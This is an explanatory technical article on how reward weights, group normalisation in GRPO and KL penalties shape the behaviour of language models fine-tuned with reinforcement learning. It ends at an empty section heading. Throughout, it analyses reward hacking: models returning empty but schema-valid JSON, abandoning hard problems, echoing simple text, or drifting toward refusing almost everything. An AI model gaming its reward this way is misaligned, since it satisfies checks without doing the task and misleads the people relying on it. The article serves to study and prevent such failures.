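# How sensitive fine-tuned language models are to reward weights, and how that sensitivity is measured and reported

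## Reward weights and the behaviours they can change

Many language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning late in their training, when they can already write fluent text. The model answers a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score often combines several terms, such as whether the answer is right, whether it follows a required format, and how long it is. Developers multiply each term by a number, called a reward weight, that sets how much the term counts. A model is sensitive to its reward weights if changing only those weights considerably changes its behaviour after training.

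This concern predates its application to language models. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning in general, cites earlier work in which small adjustments to the weights drastically changed behaviour. It adds that practitioners often pick weights in advance and then correct them by trial and error.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output, so the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. In each training step, the software samples some outputs from the current policy and computes a reward for each. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make outputs with better rewards more likely and those with worse rewards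 less likely. A training run repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times.

Most recipes also charge the model for drifting away from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take outputs from the trained policy, compute the logarithm of how much more probable each one is now than under the starting model, and average. The result is zero if the two models are identical. With β, the KL coefficient, as the price of drift, training tries to maximise

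average reward − β · (KL divergence from the starting model).

The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways the designer did not intend. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples of recent developers who leave it out.

Sampling limits which behaviours a reward can change. An output that is never sampled is never scored, even if it would have scored well, so the effect of a reward depends partly on what the model already tends to write.

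### A composite reward for data extraction

Suppose the task is to read an invoice and return ten fields (supplier, date, total and so on) as a JSON object, a text format for labelled data that other software can parse. A schema lists the permitted fields and the type of value each may hold. This particular schema makes no field compulsory, so an empty pair of braces passes the check. A composite reward, meaning one score that adds several weighted terms, might be

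R = correctness − w₁ · (schema violation) − w₂ · (length).

Correctness is the share of the ten fields with the right value. Schema violation is 1 if the output breaks the schema anywhere and 0 otherwise. Length is the number of tokens divided by a limit of 200. The penalty weights are w₁ and w₂. This example fixes w₂ at 0.2 and compares three outputs. The flawed answer has all ten values right but gives the total as text where the schema requires a number. The clean answer has the same values but gives the total as a number. The third output is an empty object.

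| Output | Correctness | Schema violation | Length | R | R at w₁ = 0.5 | R at w₁ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 − w₁ | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Clean answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Empty object | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The last two columns differ only in w₁, but the flawed answer and the empty object swap ranks between them. They earn the same reward at w₁ = 0.902. Above that weight, an answer with every invoice value correct but one formatting error earns less than an empty object.

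The clean answer scores highest throughout, so the reversal does not necessarily do harm. If the model often writes clean answers, training will reinforce them at either weight. But if it makes the slip nearly every time, its outputs are mostly flawed answers with an occasional empty object, and training at w₁ = 1.5 reinforces the empty object. An output that satisfies the checked rules but does little or none of the task is called a trivial valid output.

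Published rewards can contain the same ordering. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON. Their reward gives weight 1.0 to parseable JSON, 1.0 to the presence of the required keys, 0.5 to conventional formatting (which scores at most 0.8 before weighting) and 0.5 to correct content, with a small penalty for unsuitable length. Under those weights, a parseable object with every key and no correct content can score 2.4, while perfect content in JSON that does not parse scores at most 1.9. Hu and Wu nevertheless report 92.1% valid JSON and a content accuracy of 84.5%, so the model did not learn to write empty recipes. An answer that is correct in both format and content scores 2.9, and presumably enough of these appeared in the samples for the model to learn from them.

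Other models did learn trivial behaviours. In *ExpThink* (2026), which studied how to shorten models' mathematical reasoning, the harshest setting gave long correct answers a reward of zero, the same as wrong ones. This was enough to make the model write very short outputs, even though long correct answers never scored below wrong ones. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a text generator whose combined penalties, including those for repetition and lack of diversity, outweighed its positive reward. The model fell back on echoing simple text, and the developers cut the penalties by 60 to 75% to restore the balance. The same pattern occurs outside language models. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) trained an agent with separate penalties for elapsed time and for accelerating in either direction. With the time weight at zero, the agent could learn to choose the null action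 at every step, which incurs no acceleration penalty.

A reward can penalize bad format by multiplying instead of subtracting. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of structured output from models that read images, multiplies the share of matching fields by 1.0 if the output fits the schema and by 0.8 if it does not. Under that rule, the flawed answer would score 0.8 and the empty object zero, and any positive multiplier would keep them in that order. A harsher option is a gate, such as the one used for *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), a parser for Japanese documents, which sets the whole reward to zero if the output does not parse as JSON. Neither scheme has a w₁ to tune, but the multiplier and the gate's conditions are similar design choices.

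### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many experiments on reward weights use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The company DeepSeek introduced it to make training cheaper, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts: GRPO does away with the extra network that earlier methods trained to estimate how good an output should be. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. If output i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

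Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ = (1/G) Σⱼ rⱼ and σ = √[(1/G) Σⱼ (rⱼ − μ)²].

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Subtracting μ and dividing by σ is called group normalisation. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it, with advantages further from zero having a stronger effect. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Some divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing σ, which is why *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives ±0.7071 for a group of two outputs with unequal rewards, where the formula above gives ±1.

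When the three extraction outputs form one group, the advantages at w₁ = 0.5 are −0.09 for the flawed answer, 1.27 for the clean one and −1.18 for the empty object. At w₁ = 1.5 they are −1.13, 1.30 and −0.16. The clean answer's advantage is about the same at both weights.

A group of four may contain no clean answer, only three flawed answers and one empty object. At w₁ = 0.5, each flawed answer gets +0.58 and the empty object gets −1.73. At w₁ = 1.5 the signs reverse, so the empty object gets +1.73. The size of the gap between the rewards cancels out because σ scales with it. Moving w₁ from 0.89 to 0.91 would therefore have the same effect on the update as moving it from 0.5 to 1.5. A term's effective weight, its influence on the update after normalisation, can thus differ from its weight in the formula. *LEAD* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a length weight in groups where every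 answer is correct.

The trained model will not necessarily change abruptly at w₁ = 0.902, because real prompts vary. A flawed answer with only six correct fields, for example, ties with the empty object at w₁ = 0.502. A training batch mixes many such cases, so the total push may reverse gradually as w₁ rises, even though the push from each group reverses at a single value.

### Settings outside the reward

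Reward weights determine how outputs rank by reward. Several other settings affect the result of a run without changing that ranking. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter step. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the reference model. Standard GRPO adds this penalty to the loss rather than the reward (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so β does not pass through group normalisation as w₁ does. A clipping limit caps how much one update can gain from changing an output's probability.

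Group size, G, can also change a model's behaviour, and it is easy to overlook. If a model writes the clean answer 10% of the time, a group of four has a 34% chance of containing at least one, and a group of sixteen has an 81% chance. The harmful comparison, in which a group contains only flawed answers and empty objects, is therefore much rarer in groups of sixteen. A developer who doubled w₁ and quadrupled G at once could not tell which change had affected the behaviour.

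Good reporting separates the settings that all runs share from those that vary. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has one table for the settings common to all its GRPO variants (learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, β of 1 × 10⁻³, groups of four) and another for the length-penalty values, which differ by domain. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and kept every setting except the reward the same across eleven configurations.

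A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in the value of one or more chosen settings. Even in a careful sweep, two runs with the same reward weights rarely match exactly, because the order of the data and the outputs sampled during training vary by chance. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Running the same configuration with several seeds measures run-to-run variation, which is the spread in results when the reward weights stay the same.

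Some runs collapse, meaning that they fall into a narrow, low-quality way of answering and stay there. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a sudden failure "from which the policy never recovers". Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its mean reasoning length drops below a threshold for the task, such as 500 tokens on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps. An extraction study would need a different test, perhaps a sustained rise in the share of empty objects. Liu and colleagues use "reward collapse" to mean that the normalisation calculation maps different combinations of rewards to the same advantage, which can happen even in a run that goes well.

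### Three meanings of "sensitive"

Papers use "sensitive" to describe at least three different findings. The figures below, invented to illustrate them, give the share of outputs that are empty objects in a sweep over w₁ in the extraction task, with five seeds at each weight.

| w₁ | Steep but smooth change | Abrupt switch | Change in how often training fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% in every run | 2% in every run | 2% in every run |
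| 0.8 | 21% in every run | 2% in every run | 2% in four runs, 98% in one (mean 21%) |
| 1.0 | 60% in every run | 98% in every run | 2% in two runs, 98% in three (mean 60%) |
| 1.2 | 98% in every run | 98% in every run | 98% in every run |

When behaviour changes steeply but smoothly with a reward weight, intermediate weights produce intermediate behaviour, and results are similar across seeds. A developer can tune such a system because a small error in the weight has a proportionate effect. The sweep in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows a smooth change, though not an especially steep one. As the penalty strength w decreased from 1.0, responses grew smoothly longer, and task performance improved and then levelled off.

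In an abrupt switch, behaviour changes from one kind to another with little or nothing in between. Establishing one requires two neighbouring weights that produce different kinds of behaviour consistently across seeds, and further runs between them to narrow the transition interval, the range of weights over which the change happens. Two widely spaced settings are not enough, because they don't show how behaviour changes between them. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that one model settled into a near-uniform template without a penalty for invalid output. This establishes a difference in kind, but not how gradually the template would disappear as the penalty rose from zero. A rapid change during training doesn't establish an abrupt switch either, because behaviour can change quickly over training steps and still vary gradually with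 the weight. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), for example, the median probability of answering collapsed within ten steps under a penalty for errors, which doesn't show how sharply the outcome depends on the size of the penalty.

A single sweep can produce both smooth and abrupt changes in behaviour. *VisionThink* (2025) trained a model that either answers from a small image or requests a larger one, and varied a threshold in its penalty rule rather than a weight. The model requested the larger image more often as the threshold rose, with little sensitivity in a middle range, until it did so every time.

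The last column of the table covers cases where each run ends in one of two states and the weight changes the probability of ending in the bad one. Only repeated runs at the same weight can reveal this. Lee and colleagues had two runs that differed only in seed, both with no length penalty on wrong answers. One finished at 84.4% accuracy and the other collapsed to 59.6%. Two runs show that both outcomes are possible but give very little information about how likely each one is. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a fuller picture. It trained on a reward derived from the model's own assessment of its answers and varied the number of training problems. Near a critical number, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, and the probability of collapse went from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grew by a factor of a few. That experiment did not vary a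 reward weight, so it is evidence only that training can behave this way.

Sweeps that report only averages cannot distinguish the first column from the third, since the means are the same at every weight. Sweeps with a single run per weight could by chance give 2%, 2%, 98% and 98% in the third case, which would look the same as the abrupt switch.

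## What theory predicts about the best policy as a weight changes

When training lowers a model's score for drifting from its starting point, algebra is enough to find the policy that would score highest. It also shows how that policy changes as a penalty weight rises, and whether to expect a gradual change or something that looks like a switch. These predictions describe the policy that training aims for, which a real run may not reach.

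### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt. Let r(y) be the reward that output y earns before the penalty, c(y) the quantity that the penalty charges for (a schema violation, say, or length), and π₀ the starting model. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average of [r(y) − w·c(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the average runs over outputs sampled from π. The KL term averages log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the same outputs, so the two parts combine:

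J(π) = −β · average of log[π(y) / q(y)], where q(y) = π₀(y) · exp[(r(y) − w·c(y)) / β].

The values of q would form a probability distribution except that they don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(w), fixes that and gives a policy π_w(y) = q(y)/Z(w). In terms of this policy,

J(π) = β · log Z(w) − β · KL(π‖π_w).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_w is the unique best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier. The best policy is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled, an operation usually called exponential tilting.

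Z(w) cancels when two outputs are compared, which leaves a simple rule:

log odds under the best policy = log odds under the starting model + (difference in reward) / β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two outputs multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their starting odds however small β is.

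Raising w by some amount changes the log odds between two outputs by that amount times the difference in their penalties, divided by β. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) states the general result that tilting a distribution by a linear reward of this kind keeps it in the same family and only shifts its parameter. For a fixed β above zero, the best policy therefore moves along one smooth curve as w changes, though it can move fast enough that a coarse sweep misses the whole transition.

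### Where sensitivity peaks

The speed comes from differentiating log π_w(y) with respect to w. The exponent contributes −c(y)/β, and Z(w) contributes the mean of c divided by β, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Together they give

d log π_w(y) / dw = −[c(y) − mean c] / β.

Outputs with an above-average penalty lose probability and the others gain it. Multiplying by π_w(y) and by any quantity of interest, then summing over outputs, gives the rate at which that quantity's mean changes. For the penalty and the reward the rates are

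d(mean c)/dw = −Var(c) / β and d(mean r)/dw = −Cov(r, c) / β.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance formula for a path between any two rewards, and a change in w is one such path.

A variance is never negative, so the mean penalty cannot rise as its weight rises. How fast it falls depends on how mixed the outputs are at that weight. If nearly all or nearly none of them break the schema, the variance is small and the weight has little effect. For a penalty that takes two values, the variance is largest when the policy splits evenly between them. A sweep that stays on one side of that even split will show a flat response, even if extending its range modestly would have shown a steep one.

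As w increases, the reward falls if the penalised outputs tend to be the more correct ones and rises if they tend to be the worse ones. The covariance depends on the current policy, so its sign can change as w increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a derivative of this kind to define a "hacking threshold", the point past which optimising harder against an imperfect reward starts to lower the true reward.

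### A two-strategy example

Suppose the model in the extraction task can respond to any invoice with either a full answer or an empty valid object. A full answer has an expected correctness of 0.7 and breaks the schema with probability 0.2. An empty object never breaks the schema and has an expected correctness of 0.1, because it is partly right for the invoices that leave most fields blank. The starting model writes 99 full answers for every empty object.

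Ignoring length, the expected rewards are 0.7 − 0.2w and 0.1. They are equal at w = 3. The odds of a full answer under the best policy are

99 · exp[(0.6 − 0.2w) / β].

At w = 3 the exponent is zero, so the odds stay at their starting value of 99 to 1. They become even at w = 3 + β · log(99) / 0.2, where the reward gap is large enough to offset those starting odds. Since log(99) is about 4.595, this gives w ≈ 4.15 for β = 0.05 and w ≈ 3.23 for β = 0.01.

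| w | Full answers at β = 0.05 | Full answers at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 99% | 99% |
| 3.2 | 98% | 64% |
| 3.5 | 93% | 0.4% |
| 4.0 | 64% | under 0.1% |
| 4.5 | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 5.0 | 3% | under 0.1% |

When the share of full answers falls from 90% to 10%, the odds go from 9:1 to 1:9 and the log odds change by 4.394. This requires changing w by 4.394 · β / 0.2, which is about 1.1 for β = 0.05 and 0.22 for β = 0.01. The narrower interval is 7% of the weight at which the switch happens, and a sweep that tried only w = 3 and w = 3.5 would miss it.

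In this example, with β = 0.05, changing w by 0.01 at the even split changes the share of full answers by one percentage point. At w = 3, where the policy still gives one kind of answer 99% of the time, the same change in w has about 1/25 of that effect.

The switching weight also depends on the starting model. At β = 0.05, it would be 3.55 if the model began at 9 to 1 and 4.73 if it began at 999 to 1, so a weight tuned on one model may be wrong for another with the same reward. Dymetman makes the same point about β. To get 90% valid outputs from a valid-or-invalid reward, β must be about 0.23 if the starting model's outputs are valid 10% of the time, and 0.45 if they are valid half the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which a flawed judge overrates some rare bad outputs. If these outputs have starting probability ε and a reward advantage γ, they make up half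 of the best policy's outputs once γ/β reaches log[(1 − ε)/ε]. For ε = 1%, this threshold is again 4.595.

It is debatable how reassuring this smoothness is. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every action some probability if the starting model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a narrow set of actions. The starting model here meets that condition, but at w = 5 and β = 0.01 the best policy writes a full answer with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too low for any training run to sample one.

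### What the model can tell in advance

The example puts expected rewards in the exponent, as does *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. This is correct only if the policy chooses between strategies without information about which prompts will fail. The result changes a lot if it has that information.

Suppose one invoice in five has a layout that makes every full answer break the schema, the other four never cause a violation, and the model can tell them apart. Correctness is 0.7 on both kinds. On the difficult layout, a full answer always incurs the penalty, so at β = 0.05 the best policy switches to empty objects at w ≈ 0.83. On the other invoices, a full answer incurs no penalty, so the best policy keeps writing full answers at any weight. Overall, full answers fall from nearly 100% to about 80% and stay there, without the near-total loss at w ≈ 4.15. A real model can probably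 predict to some extent which inputs will cause violations, which would put it between these two cases.

The example also gives the model no way to repair its answers. Suppose it can also write a careful answer, with correctness 0.7 and no violations, and that the starting model does so once for every 99 ordinary full answers. At β = 0.05, the careful answer becomes more likely than the ordinary one at w ≈ 1.15, well below the weight at which the empty object becomes competitive, and it is more likely than the empty object at every weight. As with the earlier clean answer, training can reinforce the careful answer only if it appears in the samples.

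### Why one length penalty cannot suit every problem

Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, a method for shortening the reasoning of language models, compare solving a problem with giving up on it. A correct answer earns 1, each token costs w, and the shortest correct solution takes L* tokens, so it earns 1 − w·L*. A wrong answer of almost no length earns about 0. Solving the problem pays better only if

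w < 1 / L*.

This "solvability bound" assumes that an attempt of L* tokens always works. If it works with probability s, its expected reward is s − w·L* and the limit falls to s/L*. If a quick guess is right with probability g, the limit falls further, to (s − g)/L*. (A similar comparison, with a penalty for errors in place of length, gives the confidence below which abstaining pays better than answering.)

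The limit is lower for hard problems because their solutions are both longer and less likely to succeed. *The Halt Vector* (2026), another study of shorter reasoning, found that correct answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. The table uses these lengths as stand-ins for L*, and its success rates are invented.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a correct answer | 2,342 | 7,365 |
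| Assumed success rate | 95% | 20% |
| Limit on w if success is certain, per thousand tokens | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Limit on w at the assumed success rate, per thousand tokens | 0.41 | 0.027 |

A weight of 0.2 per thousand tokens works well on the easy problem. Halving the length of a correct answer raises its reward by 0.23, which at β = 0.05 makes the short version about 100 times more likely relative to the long one. On the hard problem, a full attempt earns −1.27 on average, far less than an immediate wrong answer. Lowering the weight to 0.025 makes the hard problem worth attempting, but halving the easy answer then raises its reward by only 0.03, which makes the short version 1.8 times more likely. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) likewise describes a fixed coefficient as too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones.

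As in the invoice example, the model's initial preference delays the switch. If the model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a full attempt and β is 0.05, it makes a full attempt half the time at a weight of about 0.06 per thousand tokens on the hard problem and 0.50 on the easy one. Average accuracy over a training set of mixed difficulty could therefore fall smoothly as the weight rises, even though the model has already stopped making full attempts at the hardest problems.

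The usual remedy is to vary the weight with difficulty. Feng and colleagues compute it from the share of sampled answers that are correct, so it approaches zero when almost none are. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the same share. Neither rule follows strictly from the bound. A low success rate need not mean a long solution, and the penalty in *PACE* uses lengths rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each group, so a limit in tokens does not apply to it directly. When Feng and colleagues removed their controls, accuracy ranged from 0.96 on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark to 0.07 on the hardest. This gap fits the argument, but the comparison also removed a device that supplied the opening steps of a solution, so a uniform weight may not be the only cause.

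*SmartThinker* (2026) derives a limit that moves in the opposite direction from the one in *PACE*. It requires that no correct answer score below its group's average, because training makes below-average answers less likely. The resulting upper limit on the weight is proportional to the share of wrong answers in the group, so it falls to zero on problems the model always solves, where *PACE* would allow the strongest penalty. If every answer in a group is correct, any length penalty must push the longest ones below average, which is the intended effect in *PACE* but is ruled out in *SmartThinker*. Which weights are safe therefore depends on what the developer is trying to protect.

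Per-problem limits do not always work better in practice either. *The Halt Vector* calculated from cached answers that a single token limit would leave roughly 52% of problems with no useful signal. In training, however, a naive global penalty shortened reasoning by 5.9%, while the best per-problem budget shortened it by 4.5%. Both reductions were small, and accuracy was slightly higher with the per-problem budget (0.830 against 0.803).

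### A consistency test

Suppose that a developer trains policy A under one set of weights and policy B under another. If both policies are optimal, then, leaving KL aside, each should score at least as well as the other under the weights it was trained with. Anyone can check this without knowing the best policy. If B scores higher than A under A's weights, A cannot be the best policy for them.

For example, suppose training at w = 1 produces policy A, with correctness 0.60 and a violation rate of 0.10, and training at w = 2 produces policy B, with correctness 0.65 and a violation rate of 0.05. At w = 1, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.60, so the training run at w = 1 failed to find the best policy for that weight. B's higher correctness is therefore not evidence that a higher weight is intrinsically better for correctness.

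A larger KL penalty may offset B's lead of 0.10 if B drifted further from the starting model than A did. At β = 0.05, B's divergence would have to exceed A's by more than 2 to cancel the lead. If both policies were perfectly trained, the formula for J(π) with KL included implies that A should beat B by exactly β · KL(B‖A) under A's weights.

Adding the two inequalities gives a second test, in which the KL terms and the reward r cancel. If two runs use the same β and differ only in w, the run with the higher w must have an equal or lower mean penalty. Both tests hold even if the network cannot represent the ideal policy π_w, as long as each run found the best policy it could represent. Any paper that reports each reward term separately for several weights has enough data for both tests, though the scores should come from the training prompts, and small violations may only be sampling error.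 Passing the tests proves little, because two badly trained policies can also satisfy the inequalities.

### Whether training gets there

This theory does not show that gradient training reaches the best policy. Dymetman distinguishes two obstacles: the network may be unable to represent that policy, and the optimiser may fail to find it even if the network can represent it.

Dymetman illustrates both with a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid. As β shrinks, the ideal policy keeps all nine in their original proportions. Dymetman first restricted the model so that its last token could depend only on the middle one, which meant it could not represent the ideal policy. The restricted model placed 97% of its probability on three sequences at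 β = 0.2, and 97% on a single one at β = 0.1. When he lifted the restriction, the model could represent the ideal policy, but exact gradient training from the starting model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the result depended on the training path as well as the final settings.

When β is small, the objective penalizes such misses only slightly. At β = 0.01, a policy whose divergence from the best one is 3 has a J only 0.03 lower, so two runs can score almost the same and behave quite differently.

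Some recent recipes set β to zero, and the theory then predicts even less. In the invoice example, the best policy would jump from all full answers to all empty objects at exactly w = 3. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, any mix of them is equally good under the objective. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, training still concentrates on whichever correct answer started with the highest probability. It attributes this to the training dynamics, because that answer earns no more reward than the other correct ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The two accounts are compatible, because when the objective scores several answers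 equally, the training dynamics determine which one the model favours.

Runs without a KL penalty still stop after a finite number of steps, which can make the jump more gradual. In the simplest idealised dynamics, the log odds between two outputs change at a constant rate equal to their difference in reward. After training for a time T, the policy is then exactly the tilted policy with β = 1/T. Stopping early here has the same effect as a KL penalty, and training for longer narrows the range of weights over which behaviour changes. Two sweeps over the same weights could therefore show changes of different sharpness because one ran for more steps.

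## How the training algorithm alters the weight actually applied

In the formula for the best policy, doubling the penalty weight w doubles the penalty. This is often not true in GRPO, because the effect of a given w depends on the other outputs in the group. In the invoice example, the group contained only two levels of reward, so group normalisation removed the effect of the gap's size.

### One rule-breaker in a group of eight

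Suppose the model writes eight correct answers to a prompt and one of them breaks a formatting rule. The seven clean answers earn 1 and the rule-breaker earns 1 − w. The mean is 1 − w/8, so the rule-breaker falls 7w/8 below it, and the standard deviation is √7 · w/8. The rule-breaker's advantage is

−(7w/8) / (√7 · w/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65,

and each clean answer gets +0.38. Since w has cancelled, a weight of 0.01 produces the same update as a weight of 10. (With G − 1 in the standard deviation, the figure is −2.47.) The small constant that prevents division by zero makes a difference only at minute weights. If it is 0.0001, the advantage is still −2.57 at w = 0.01, but it shrinks to −0.66 at w = 0.0001.

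Now suppose that four of the eight answers are correct, four are wrong and earn 0, and one of the correct ones breaks the rule. Most of the standard deviation then comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, and the rule-breaker's advantage is (4 − 7w) / √(16 − 8w + 7w²).

| w | Rule-breaker, all eight correct | Rule-breaker, four correct | Clean correct answer, four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
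| 0.01 | −2.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.65 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | −2.65 | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| 1.0 | −2.65 | −0.77 | 1.29 |

In the mixed group, training reinforces the rule-breaking answer when w is below about 0.57 and discourages it when w is higher. The penalty's influence, measured by the gap between the last two columns, grows from 0.2 at w = 0.1 to 2.1 at w = 1. In the all-correct group, the gap is 3.02 at every weight. At w = 0.1, the penalty for the same violation therefore has about 15 times as much influence when all eight answers are correct.

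As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct answers. In groups of eight, the share is 0.4% if each answer is correct with probability 0.5, 6% at 0.7, and 43% at 0.9. A run with w fixed at 0.1 can thus apply a much heavier penalty near the end than at the start. A model that starts out more accurate gets the heavier penalty from the first step, so two models can respond differently to the same sweep for this reason alone.

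### Length penalties when every answer is wrong

The weight also cancels when every answer in a group is wrong and only a length penalty separates them. Lee and colleagues partly attribute the collapse of their runs, which occurred even with a very small length penalty on wrong answers, to such groups. They argue that as the answers approach the same length, the standard deviation goes to zero and the advantages diverge.

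With two wrong answers of different lengths, each reward lies half the difference between the rewards from their mean, and the standard deviation is also half that difference. The ratio is therefore 1 however close the lengths are, as the paper's equation shows, so the advantages do not diverge. The proof in the paper's appendix lets the standard deviation of the lengths shrink while holding the difference between them fixed, which is impossible with two outputs.

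A similar limit holds for any group size G. Let d be one output's deviation from the mean reward. The deviations in a group sum to zero, so those of the other G − 1 outputs sum to −d, and their squares sum to at least d²/(G − 1). Adding d² and dividing by G gives a variance of at least d²/(G − 1), so no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size. For the groups of 16 that Lee and colleagues used, the limit is 3.87. In the group of eight, the advantage of the one output that breaks the rule is exactly at the limit of √7 in size.

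The stabilising constant shrinks the advantages further as the lengths in a group converge. For example, with w = 0.01, a constant of 0.0001, and lengths measured as a fraction of an 8,192-token limit, the advantages keep 86% of their nominal size when the standard deviation of the lengths is 500 tokens, but only 38% when it is 50 tokens.

When every answer in a group is wrong and there is no length penalty, the answers earn equal rewards (assuming they are all formatted alike), so their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model. With a length penalty weighted at 0.01, the group produces an update of ordinary size that favours its shorter answers, and a weight of 0.3 produces nearly the same update. For these groups, almost all of the change happens between a weight of zero and the smallest weight a developer is likely to try.

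How often this matters depends on the hardest problems. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the model solves a problem 20% of the time, 2.8% of groups of 16 are all wrong, and if it solves the problem 70% of the time, almost none are. But on a problem it solves only 2% of the time, 72% of groups are all wrong. A training set with many such problems could produce many all-wrong groups even if average accuracy were high.

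It is less clear that this mechanism caused the collapses. For the runs with small weights, the paper gives the wrong-answer term as −w · (1 − length/limit), which penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. Normalisation would then push wrong answers to become longer, so either the printed formula contains an error or the explanation does not fit those runs.

Normalisation also amplifies pass-or-fail length penalties, although Lee and colleagues argue that these are immune because the penalty doesn't vary with length on either side of the limit. If a group has one wrong answer over the limit and 15 wrong answers under it, the long one gets a normalised score of −3.87 whatever the penalty's weight. The pass-or-fail penalty stops affecting training once every answer is under the limit, whereas a continuous penalty always favours a shorter answer.

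### An effective penalty of one when answers are rare

The same arithmetic can change how cautious a model learns to be. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer is right with probability q, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when q exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 0.82 for w = 4.5.

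Suppose the model abstains so often that a group of G outputs rarely contains more than one answer. If a single answer earns r and the abstentions earn 0, the mean reward is r/G and the standard deviation is |r| · √(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is therefore +√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, the average push towards answering is proportional to q − (1 − q). This is positive when q is above one half, so the model trains as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1, whatever value the developer chose.

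With a penalty of w = 4.5, answers that are right 70% of the time lose 0.65 points on average, but training makes them more common. With a lenient penalty of w = 0.25, answers that are right 40% of the time gain 0.25 points on average, but training makes them less common. The developer gets the intended rule only with w = 1.

This happens when the share of prompts answered is well below 1/G. When a group typically contains several answers, the push has the same sign as the expected score, so the intended threshold applies. For w = 4.5 and q between 0.5 and 0.82, training pushes the model to answer more when answers are rare and less when they are common. Its answer rate should settle around 1/G, so the group size determines how often it answers these questions.

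Che and colleagues confirmed the calculation by enumerating every possible group. They also trained a four-parameter component to choose between answering and abstaining, using features from a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model. When answers were rare, the push was the same at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Quadrupling the group size from 64 to 256 moved the boundary between the two regimes by a factor of 3.79, compared with a prediction of about 4.

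This is good evidence for the arithmetic, but it comes from a much simpler system than a fully trained language model. The same paper's full-model runs, which drifted towards refusing almost everything, do not test this result because their algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling more, a common remedy for uninformative groups, would not restore the penalty, since the remaining groups still have the same advantages.

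### Normalising each reward separately

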